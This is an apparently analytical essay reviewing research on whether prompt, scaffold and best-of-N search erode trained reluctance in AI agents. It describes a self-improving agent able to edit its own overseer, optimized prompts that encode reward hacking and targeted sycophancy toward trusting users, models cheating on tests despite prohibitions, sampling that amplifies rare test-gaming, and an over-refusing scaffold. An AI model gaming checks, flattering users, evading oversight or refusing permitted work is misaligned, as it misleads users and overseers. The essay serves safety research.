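Robeyns and colleagues built an agent that edits its own code. In each round, the best version so far studies an archive of earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and implements it. The new version is then scored on benchmarks. Over 15 rounds, the agent's success rate on a sample of 50 real software problems rose from 17% to 53%.

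On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, a second run brought only marginal gains. The system's reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on these two benchmarks by itself, while the whole system averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's crude reasoning aids interrupted the model's own reasoning. They conclude that changing only the scaffold seems to have limits, and that also updating the system's weights would probably be riskier. Repeated sampling has a firmer limit, since returning the best of $N$ outputs can make any particular output at most $N$ times as likely.

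Robeyns and colleagues also argue that people can watch this kind of search. A web interface shows what the agent and its sub-agents are doing. A separate process, the overseer, uses a language model to check on the agents every 30 seconds by default, and it can message them or stop them. The researchers think that because the weights stay fixed, it would be difficult, though not impossible, for the model to hide messages in its written reasoning.

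But a scaffold that can improve performance only so much could still remove a lot of a model's reluctance, because the model needs no new ability to stop asking for permission. The score on software problems also tripled, so the search had plenty of room to change the agent's behaviour on tasks the model couldn't already do well alone.

The overseer is a weak safeguard too, because the agent can edit it along with everything else. The search ranks versions by

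$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right),$$

where $p$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ the cost per problem and $t$ the time, with a further penalty for runs that time out. Saving 40 cents per problem raises $U$ by 0.01, as much as gaining two percentage points on the benchmark. If the cost includes the overseer's calls to a language model, a version that calls it less often gains an advantage. Robeyns and colleagues don't report that this happened, but the formula contains nothing to discourage it.

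Inspection can also miss side effects that the text never states. Zhang and colleagues tested skills that experts had written for legitimate work and that contained no harmful instructions. The skills raised the rate of unsafe actions by an average of 12.7 points. A reviewer would probably have approved every one of them, and it took tests on harmful requests to find the effect. Robeyns and colleagues themselves suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each new version must pass.

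### Training for helpfulness may leave safety in place

If a trained reluctance can survive further training of the weights, a new prompt may seem unlikely to remove it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the best evidence of such survival.

Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the results of an agent's tool calls. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry a hidden risk. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine without giving the amount, and the safe response is to ask for the dose rather than guess it. Another language model gives each run separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

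Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. The training method was direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of outputs for the same task and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The pairs came from 3,888 runs by 27 models, and the preferred run had to score at least 2 points higher on the trait in question. Half of the tasks were used for training and half for testing. Two language models acted as judges, and each trained model's final scores came from the judge whose ratings had not been used to train it.

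Plaut expected to find safe models that became unsafe after training for helpfulness. But the models were unsafe from the start, and usually acted at the first opportunity. He therefore trained them for safety first and for helpfulness second, and measured how much of the safety remained:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}} ,$$

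where $S$ is the safety score. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training took nothing away, and 0 means that it undid the safety training completely. The average was 0.84, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. In the opposite order, almost none of the helpfulness gains survived the safety training.

The table averages Plaut's scores over the four models and both judges, for the training setting that allowed larger changes.

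| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |

Helpfulness training alone left helpfulness unchanged. When it followed safety training, it restored only about 0.14 of the 0.74 points of helpfulness that the safety training had removed. Safety may therefore have persisted because the helpfulness training barely worked. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out. Across all his training runs, models that gained safety tended to lose helpfulness, with a linear fit explaining 77% of the variance, so more effective helpfulness training might have reduced safety more.

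Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found much larger losses. They fine-tuned three open models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation and, separately, of coding. They also fine-tuned two commercial models on the coding data. The training generally improved performance on harmless tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, went from 50.8% to 83.9% on simulated household tasks that agents solve by writing code. The next table shows how the models responded to harmful tasks before and after training.

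| Model | Domain | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | Code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
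| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Attack success rose in all eight cases, but refusals fell in only six. Two of the web agents refused slightly more often after training yet completed far more harmful tasks, so they must have improved largely because they became more competent. Llama's web agent more clearly became less reluctant, refusing about 20 of the 63 harmful tasks before training and only 5 afterwards.

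Even then, the fine-tuned models had kept much of what they needed to refuse harmful tasks, though they no longer refused by default. Hahm and colleagues found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful words from harmless ones. Starting the Llama web agent's response with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. A search for better opening phrases, scored on both refusals and task success, raised refusals on web tasks by an average of 68 points and lowered task success by less than 2 points.

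Several differences between the two studies could explain their results. Hahm and colleagues trained models to imitate successful runs on harmless tasks, where refusing is never the right answer, while Plaut's training compared better and worse runs on risky tasks. Plaut's measure of safety mostly covers asking and checking during legitimate work, while theirs covers harmful requests. Plaut also gave his models new safety training on the same kind of task he later tested. Hahm and colleagues relied on the developers' original safety training, which may not have prepared the models to work as agents. The most important difference for search is that Hahm and colleagues' training clearly improved task performance and Plaut's did not, because a search that keeps only high scorers is more like training that improves performance.

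Neither study searched for prompts that improve task success, and a reluctance that remains in the weights may not show in the model's behavior in the context that such a search selects.

### What follows if contexts without reluctance score higher

If a developer wants the reluctance but the contexts in which it disappears score higher, defenders of this view must concede that a search will tend to select those contexts, as it selected the least reluctant of the five prompts in the earlier example.

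Defenders of this view can still argue that the loss will be small and that restoring the old prompt will reverse it. A small loss is plausible for a search over mathematics prompts, but less plausible for a search over agents that delete files or move money.

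## The view that the score decides, and that search can be aimed at values too

On a third view, search moves a system towards whatever the score rewards and has no tendency of its own to weaken or preserve trained values. A developer who wants to keep a reluctance should therefore include it in the score. Supporters can accept most of the selection argument. They reject only the premise that nothing in the score rewards reluctance, because developers choose the score. They add that a search over prompts or scaffolds produces text and code that people can read and correct before use.

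The direction of a search depends on its score. When Agrawal and colleagues inverted the score in GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, it found a prompt that ruined a model's performance in mathematics. Developers may not be able to aim a search at a value as effectively, because values are harder to measure than wrong answers.

### How much the score has to pay

In the earlier example of five prompts, scores ran from 58 for prompt A, with 20% reluctance, to 64 for prompt E, with none. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of $b$ points to a prompt's task score $t$ for each percentage point of reluctance $z$. The covariance between score and reluctance becomes

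$$\operatorname{Cov}(t + bz,\; z) = \operatorname{Cov}(t, z) + b\,\operatorname{Var}(z).$$

The covariance between reluctance and the task score alone was −15, and the variance of reluctance is 50, so any bonus above $15/50 = 0.3$ makes the covariance positive. With a bonus of 0.25, the search picks prompt D, which has 5% reluctance. With 0.35 it picks prompt B, which has 15%, and with 0.5 it picks prompt A.

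A bonus that is too small therefore reduces the loss without preventing it, and the developer has to measure reluctance in many candidates to know how large the bonus should be. Adding the two numbers can also exclude reasonable compromises. Prompt C, with a score of 61 and 10% reluctance, doesn't win with a bonus of any size, although no other prompt beats it on both measures.

### Reading the winning prompt

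The main evidence that people can read what a search has found comes from Biddulph and Carroll, whose experiments the LessWrong post *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes. They ran GEPA in three settings where a shortcut earned reward:

- **Hinted MMLU.** The model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Half of the questions include a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and the model earns the reward by following the hint. On the other questions, it has to answer correctly.
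- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show whether a user accepts advice from AI uncritically. The model earns reward by agreeing with the trusting users.
- **Word chains.** The model links words through common phrases, as in "rock", "roll", "dice", and then criticises its own links. The language model that grades the chain reads this criticism, so the model does better if it insists that weak links are strong.

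Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on these rewards with reinforcement learning, and compared them with GEPA's prompts across a range of cheating rates. They checked whether each prompt described the shortcut and whether each trained model's written reasoning mentioned it. In all three settings, a significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described the shortcut. The reasoning of trained models that cheated at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

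One of the sycophancy prompts tells the model to look through a user's history before deciding what is true. If the user checks advice with doctors or lawyers, the model should treat the user's suspicion as a delusion. If the user acts on advice without review, it should confirm the suspicion. In the prompt's examples, one user who fears that the tiles at home are tracking them is told that there is no scientific evidence for this, and another is told that industrial surveillance is a documented reality. Models that learned the same behaviour through reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated trusting users differently.

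The comparison somewhat favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose settings in which a model can take the shortcut without reasoning about it in writing. Cheating on a coding task usually requires planning, so written reasoning would probably reveal more there. They also knew which shortcut to look for, because they had built it into the reward, whereas a developer reading a page-long prompt from an ordinary search doesn't know this in advance.

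### Correcting the prompt

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete only the instructions that described the shortcut. The model being prompted cheated less, and the flawed reward generally fell while the true reward, which measures what the researchers wanted, generally rose. The optimized prompts had also contained legitimate advice, which still helped without the exploit.

A developer can also use the winning prompt to repair the score. If the prompt for the multiple-choice questions tells the model to follow hints, the developer learns that the questions contain hints and can remove them before running another search. On the view that the score decides, this is the better fix, because a new search against the old score would probably find the exploit again.

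Deleting the description doesn't always remove the behaviour. In one case the remaining text described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy answers more often from hints that were fake grading scripts. In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. The model still cheated less often than under the full prompt. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot such remnants, which is plausible for the grading script but less so for an instruction about vocabulary.

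A prompt also needn't include instructions for what the model already does. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimization, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to skip it. The researchers had to strengthen the request for criticism before the test worked. Similarly, if a model already deletes files without asking under the starting prompt, the winning prompt may not mention deletion. Reading that prompt shows some of what the search added, but not how the model behaves by default.

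Choosing readable prompts may mean accepting lower performance. In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt led to as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing GEPA examples from the trained model narrowed the gap. Readability also depends on the optimizer. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose the text, can produce prompts that look like random characters.

Liu, Xia and colleagues argue in *Reflection in the Dark* that optimizers such as GEPA remain black boxes, because nobody labels the guesses behind each revision. When they gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their alternative diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt in separate steps, and it labels each guess. Those labels could show a developer worried about trained values that an instruction was added because the model had hesitated.

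A developer might instead add a prohibition to the prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this with five models on the word game Wordle and two puzzles, each of which had a hidden solution and an exploitable bug. Some prompts gave only the rules, others told the model to follow them strictly, and the strongest forbade hacking. The models still cheated in some runs under the strongest prompts. Prohibitions may reduce shortcuts, but a developer can't assume that adding one will fully restore a model's reluctance to take them.

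### Breeding scaffolds for capability and safety

A prompt doesn't need correcting afterwards if the search finds a good one. Multi-objective search tries to do this by giving each candidate several scores and keeping candidates that balance the scores in different ways.

In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) applied the idea to scaffolds that coordinate several calls to GPT-4o mini. Their search starts with seven hand-designed scaffolds and groups similar ones. Within each group, it picks parents from the Pareto front for capability and safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then edits one parent or combines two.

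They ran the search in three modes, which rewarded capability and safety, capability and harm, or capability alone. Capability was the score on a benchmark of reading comprehension (DROP), general knowledge (MMLU) or graduate-level science (GPQA). Safety was the share of adversarial prompts that the system answered safely, as judged by a language model against principles from Anthropic's constitution.

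The next table shows results from the mode that rewarded both capability and safety. The helpfulness column gives scores on another set of questions, which Rosser and Foerster used to check for trivial solutions.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Most capable | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| DROP | Safest | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | Most capable | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
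| MMLU | Safest | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | Most capable | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| GPQA | Safest | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |

The hand-designed scaffolds scored between 18.0 and 40.8 on safety, so the search made the system much safer without changing the weights. Capability barely fell on MMLU. On DROP, the safest scaffold scored 62.0 on capability, while the best hand-designed one scored 78.0, which is hard to reconcile with Rosser and Foerster's claim that capability held steady or improved.

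A score that rewards refusals can produce a system that refuses too much. The science scaffold with a safety score of 95.2 tended to answer questions outside its domain with a stock refusal, and its helpfulness score fell to 49.6. Rosser and Foerster excluded such scaffolds when they chose the best ones. The science scaffold they preferred scored only 49.2 for safety but 86.8 for helpfulness.

When the search rewarded capability alone, safety rose only modestly. Rosser and Foerster conclude that leaving safety out of the score doesn't push it strongly in either direction. This fits the view that search is neutral, at least for refusals on benchmarks that contain no harmful requests. But only the mode that rewarded safety also gave Claude suggestions for edits that would make a scaffold safer. Some of that mode's safety gain may therefore come from the rewriting term of the Price equation,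 and the experiment doesn't separate this from selection.

The search mode that rewarded harm produced a scaffold that gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the prompts, compared with 76.8% for the least safe hand-designed one. Rosser and Foerster infer that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find, since this search ran for half as many generations. The evidence is weak because the 4.8-point difference is no larger than the margin of error on each figure. The best of the other runs raised safety by about 45 points, though the starting scaffolds were already so unsafe that the rate of unsafe answers had less room to rise.

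The safety measurements also seem less stable than their error margins suggest. One hand-designed scaffold, which assigns roles to its agents, gave unsafe answers 46.4% of the time in the experiment that rewarded harm. In the experiment that rewarded safety, the same scaffold scored 18.0 for safety, which implies that 82% of its answers were unsafe.

### Pushing the objective that lags behind

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, searched over scaffolds for agents that write code. Their two objectives are functionality, meaning that the code passes its unit tests, and security, meaning that it withstands a known attack. A search that adds the two scores together can give up a point of one for a cheaper point of the other. Their method compares scaffolds by their largest weighted shortfall:

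$$g(H) = \max_j \; \omega_j \left( f_j^{*} - f_j(H) \right),$$

where $f_j(H)$ is scaffold $H$'s result on objective $j$, $f_j^{*}$ is the best result that any scaffold has reached so far, and $\omega_j$ is the weight of the objective. Lower values are better. A scaffold with excellent functionality and poor security can improve $g$ only by becoming more secure.

This rule can select prompt C from the earlier example. The best task score among the five prompts is 64 and the highest reluctance is 20%, so C falls short by 3 points on the score and 10 percentage points on reluctance. With a weight of 0.75 on the score and 0.25 on reluctance, C's largest weighted shortfall is 2.5, the smallest of the five. The figure is 3.0 for B, 3.75 for D, and higher for A and E.

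Yu and colleagues run several of these comparisons in parallel, some weighted towards functionality and others towards security, which keeps scaffolds that trade off the two goals differently in the population. A language model revises each scaffold based on its failures. At the end, the method selects the scaffold with the highest score on its weaker objective.

They used Gemini 3.6 Flash to compare this rule with others on 30 tasks from SecRepoBench, a benchmark of secure coding in real software projects. The searches ran on these same tasks. The figures are percentages.

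| Search | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Security as a minimum requirement | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Largest weighted shortfall | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Searching for functionality alone raised security by only 3.3 points, or one task in 30, and the gain didn't carry over to other tasks. After a search that used Meta-Harness for functionality alone, security was 3.4 points below the original scaffold's on unfamiliar types of task and 7.1 points below it on a second benchmark, BaxBench. These differences also amount to only one or two tasks each, so they show that functionality search didn't reliably improve security, but they are weak evidence that it made security worse.

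The minimum requirement did little for security because the search wasn't rewarded for exceeding it. That would be a serious fault in a method for making code more secure. It matters less when a model's trained reluctance is already at the level the developer wants and the aim is to keep it from falling.

Yu and colleagues found that better scaffolds often improved functionality and security together. Security in this sense is a skill. An agent that tests its code more thoroughly will catch ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, so both scores rise. But refusing a request or stopping to ask is a choice not to proceed, which may lower the task score however skilled the agent is. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a trained reluctance would rise along with task success.

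### Searching for refusals with the weights frozen

In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) set out to improve refusal, among other things. Their full method also trains the model, but they report separate results for changing the scaffold alone. In each round, a language model reviews recent failures and edits either a safety prompt or a bank of skills. The search accepts the edit only if it raises the average score by a set margin and does not make the system less safe, less successful on harmless tasks or worse at executing them.

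The score counts success on harmless tasks, safety on harmful requests, and both on tasks in which a tool's output contains malicious instructions. The table shows the results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. The harm score measures how far the system complies, and the last column shows performance on the benchmark's harmless tasks.

| Model | Scaffold | Harm score | Refusal rate | Harmless tasks |
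|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Original | 56.5 | 29.0% | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Searched prompt | 43.5 | 48.9% | 83.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Searched skills | 16.8 | 77.0% | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 35.0 | 7.4% | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Searched prompt | 25.4 | 34.7% | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Searched skills | 15.2 | 22.9% | 50.5 |

Searching over skills raised the refusal rate of Qwen3.5-4B from 29% to 77% with the weights unchanged, but lowered its score on harmless tasks by 5.6 points. Qwen3-4B became safer and also did better on harmless tasks. For that model, the skills found by search led to fewer refusals than the prompt found by search but a lower harm score, so refusals account for only part of the improvement.

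This is good evidence that a search can strengthen a model's reluctance when the score rewards it. But both models are small and refused few harmful requests at the start, so they had a lot of room to improve. Mao and colleagues also didn't run the same search without the safety terms. Their results therefore don't show how much a search for task success alone would have reduced refusals, or whether the safety terms would preserve refusals in a model that already refuses 95% of harmful requests.

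### Rejecting candidates that are less safe

A developer who wants only to preserve a system's reluctance can search for task success and reject any winning candidate that is less reluctant than the original system. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in searching for a better way to handle a single request. The agent attempts the task once with its default instructions and six more times with revised ones. The search keeps attempts that strike different balances between task success, the quality of the agent's steps, and safety, which here means resisting untrusted text from tools. Before returning a result, it discards every attempt that scored worse than the first on task success or safety. If no revised attempt remains, it returns the first.

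On a travel-planning benchmark, all three measures improved for each of three models. The safety result follows partly from the rule itself, which discards attempts that measure as less safe. The rule is meant to do this, and it doesn't require the developer to decide how many points of task score a refusal is worth.

The rule works less well for a prompt that will handle thousands of future requests, because the developer has to estimate its refusal rate from a sample. Suppose the original system refuses 90% of harmful requests and the developer tests each candidate on 100 of them. A candidate with a true refusal rate of 87% has nearly a one-in-four chance of refusing at least 90. In a search with many candidates, some that refuse less often than the original will pass by luck. Testing on more requests reduces the problem, and so does retesting the winner on new ones.

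### Attempts that did not work

Prompt optimization doesn't always do better than a careful human writer at getting a model to act on its values. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, studied whether models follow the values they state. They asked a model which of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, it should encourage when advising someone with a dilemma. Then they had it write the advice and measured how well the values in the advice matched those it had stated.

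Before the main experiments, Rakshit and colleagues compared experts' prompts with prompts from an optimizer, MIPROv2, on GPT-4o-mini. The experts' prompts led to better alignment between stated values and advice when the model answered directly, and the two kinds of prompt did equally well when it reasoned first. They therefore used the experts' prompts throughout.

This was a side comparison with one model and one optimizer. It measured consistency between stated values and advice, which is different from refusing or asking. That consistency is also hard to measure. The automatic judge's ratings matched those of human annotators only moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). An optimizer using such a judge gets a noisier signal than one using unit tests. The result suggests that developers can't count on an optimizer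 aimed at a value to beat a good hand-written prompt, but it doesn't show that optimization made the model's values worse.

Mao and colleagues got a more troubling result when they trained the weights of both models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Agrawal and colleagues had compared with GEPA. They used the reward that included safety, but Qwen3.5-4B's harm score on AgentHarm rose from 56.5 to 63.8, and its refusal rate fell from 29.0% to 25.1%. Qwen3-4B's harm score rose from 35.0 to 57.1. Mao and colleagues blame unstable supervision from the reward. The training tasks were simulations generated by language models, so the Qwen models may also have learned a kind of safety that didn't carry over to AgentHarm.

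### Values that the score leaves out

The main objection to this view is that a score protects only the values it measures. Suppose that the score includes a bonus for refusing harmful requests, $z$, but ignores a second reluctance, $u$, such as asking before deleting files. The selection on $u$ depends on

$$\operatorname{Cov}(t + bz,\; u) = \operatorname{Cov}(t, u) + b\,\operatorname{Cov}(z, u).$$

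If the contexts that make a model refuse more also make it ask more, the bonus protects both tendencies. If refusing and asking are unrelated, the bonus does not protect asking. If they conflict, the bonus puts asking at greater risk. A similar conflict appeared in AgentBreeder, where the scaffold with the highest safety score had become much less helpful.

SafeEvolve shows how a search for safety could lead an agent to ask fewer questions. When Mao and colleagues examined the changes the search had accepted, they found that the agent asked for unnecessary information less often. That is an improvement, but they didn't test whether the agent also asked fewer necessary questions, and the acceptance rule had no separate check for this.

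Including a value in the score may not fully protect it. Yu and colleagues compared security gains on the tasks used in the search with gains on unfamiliar types of task. One method that combined both objectives in a single score raised security on SecRepoBench by 20 points on the search tasks but not at all on the unfamiliar ones. Their own method kept about half of its gains on unfamiliar types of task in each of the two benchmarks.

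Defenders of this view can reply that the score need not cover every value. A developer can compare the winning system with the original on a much wider set of tests than the search used, and reject the winner if it has lost any reluctance that matters. Values may also change together. Mao and colleagues ran their search on simulated tasks, yet refusals rose on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark. People can also read the result to look for problems that no test covers. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends reviewing evolved code before use and keeping safeguards outside the part that the search can edit.

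The reply is convincing when developers know which reluctance they want to keep and can stage situations that test it. It is weaker when a harmless-looking instruction found by the search, such as the one in Self-Harness to produce a result early, removes a value that nobody thought to test.

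## How fast repeated sampling reaches rare behaviour

If a model special-cases the tests in 1 attempt out of 100, a system that makes 100 attempts at each task and returns the one that scores best may return a dishonest attempt far more than 1% of the time. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the weights or the context, so we can calculate how much it amplifies a rare lapse, meaning an output in which a trained reluctance fails to appear. The amplification depends on how lapse rates differ between tasks and on which outputs the verifier accepts.

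### Coverage after thousands of attempts

The best-known measurements of repeated sampling are of correct answers, which are also rare when a weak model attempts a hard problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solves.

They used five sets of tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs that a program can check (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 samples per problem on the first four sets, and 250 on the software bugs, where one sample is a whole session of reading and editing code. To estimate coverage at a smaller number of attempts $k$, they took the $N$ samples for a problem, of which $C$ were correct, and calculated the chance that a random selection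 of $k$ contains a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

averaged over all problems. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are weak by current standards, but weak models show the effect of sampling most clearly.

| Task | Model | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
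| Competitive programming | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Harder mathematics | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system of the time solved 43% of the software bugs with one attempt, and a much cheaper model beat that through repeated sampling alone. But repeated sampling only helps if the model has some chance of producing a correct answer. The Pythia models, which probably saw little code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

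Brown and colleagues noticed that coverage $c$ often follows a simple curve,

$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. The logarithm of coverage is then a power law in the number of attempts. The fit was poor for some models, most visibly on the formal proofs.

High coverage means only that at least one of the samples is correct. A user normally receives one sample, which the system has to pick. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the harder mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried choosing the answer by majority vote and with a reward model, a language model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the success rate of the best of these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

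If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, a majority vote will almost never return a cheating attempt, because the other 99% outvote it. Sampling amplifies a lapse such as cheating only when the verifier scores it higher than the model's usual behaviour.

### Why the curve is a power law

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially, so a power law would be surprising for a single problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each one, and that the power law appears only in the average across problems.

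It comes from problems with very small $p$. Suppose that the density of $p$ across problems behaves like $C p^{\alpha-1}$ near zero, for some positive constants $C$ and $\alpha$. For small $p$ we can replace $(1-p)^k$ with $e^{-pk}$, and for large $k$ the problems with larger $p$ contribute almost nothing. The average failure rate is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-pk}\,p^{\alpha-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha},$$

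where $f$ is the density and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which here is just a constant. The last step substitutes $t = pk$. When coverage is high, the failure rate is almost the same as the negative logarithm of coverage, so this is the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted.

After $k$ attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those where $p$ is around $1/k$ or less. Their number shrinks as a power of $k$, even though the chance that any given problem remains unsolved falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero.

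For example, if the density is $\alpha p^{\alpha-1}$ with $\alpha = 0.3$, the average $p$ is $0.3/1.3$, or about 23%. The table compares the share of problems still unsolved under this density with the share that would be unsolved if $p$ were 23% for every problem.

| Attempts | Unsolved, $p$ varies | Unsolved, $p$ is 23% everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 22.5% | about $4\times10^{-12}$ as a fraction |
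| 10,000 | 5.7% | effectively zero |

Each tenfold increase in attempts only about halves the share of problems left unsolved, because $10^{-0.3}$ is roughly 0.5. The first 100 attempts solve most of the problems, and the next 9,900 solve another 17%.

Real data show the same pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the published samples from *Large Language Monkeys* and reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Given the measured success rates, ten attempts would solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

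Schaeffer and colleagues found that the same power law fits repeated attempts to obtain unsafe answers from several models. The law does not hold if no problem has $p$ close to zero, because the average failure rate then falls faster than any power of $k$. They suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern.

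When a model has been trained to be reluctant to do something, its average lapse rate is a poor guide to how often repeated sampling will find a lapse. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of attempts overall. If the rate is 1% on every task, 100 attempts per task will produce at least one cheat on 63% of tasks. If the model instead cheats half the time on 2% of tasks and never on the others, 100 attempts will produce a cheat on only 2% of tasks, and more attempts won't raise that share. To predict the effect of sampling, a developer has to measure the lapse rate on each task, and especially how many tasks have low but nonzero rates.

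### Forecasts from small samples

Measuring rates that small takes many samples, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from fewer. The usual method estimates coverage at several small values of $k$ and fits a straight line to the logarithms. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several problems with this method. The estimates at different values of $k$ come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. The power law that the line represents may also hold only for large $k$, while the data cover only small $k$.

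The last fault can cause large errors. Suppose that the unsolved share is really

$$\frac{0.9}{k} + \frac{0.05}{k^{0.2}} .$$

The share of problems left unsolved is 95% after 1 attempt and about 12% after 10. A straight line through the logarithms of those two points predicts that 0.025% will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.8%, about 30 times higher, because the slowly falling second term makes up most of the total by then. If "solving a problem" means producing a lapse, a developer who relied on this prediction would expect sampling to find lapses on more tasks than it does. With other distributions, the prediction can err in the opposite direction.

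Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated the distribution of $p$ across problems and calculated the curve from it. On synthetic data, this reduced the relative error in the exponent by about a factor of ten. Kazdan and colleagues found that this procedure put too much weight on very hard problems. They replaced it with a beta-binomial model, in which each problem's $p$ comes from a flexible two-parameter distribution and the number of successes depends on $p$. They also took more of their samples from the hardest problems, since knowing whether a problem's success rate is 25% or 75% barely helps predict coverage at large $k$. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the earlier methods in every setting they tested.

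That advantage may not be general. Iyengar also models the distribution of difficulty, but found that his forecasts of coverage alone were no better than fitting a power law. His method did better when an imperfect verifier limits success, which is the more important case for shortcuts.

### What a pass filter does to a rare shortcut

Many systems for writing code use a simple loop as a pass filter. The model makes an attempt, the verifier runs the tests, and the loop returns the first attempt that passes or gives up after a fixed number of tries.

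Suppose that a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at a hard task, and that the shortcut passes the tests 95% of the time. The other 99% of attempts are honest work, which passes only 2% of the time because the task is hard. These numbers are invented, but they describe a model that is almost always honest. The chance that a single attempt is a shortcut and passes is

$$a = 0.01 \times 0.95 = 0.0095,$$

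and the chance that a single attempt passes at all is

$$s = 0.0095 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0293 .$$

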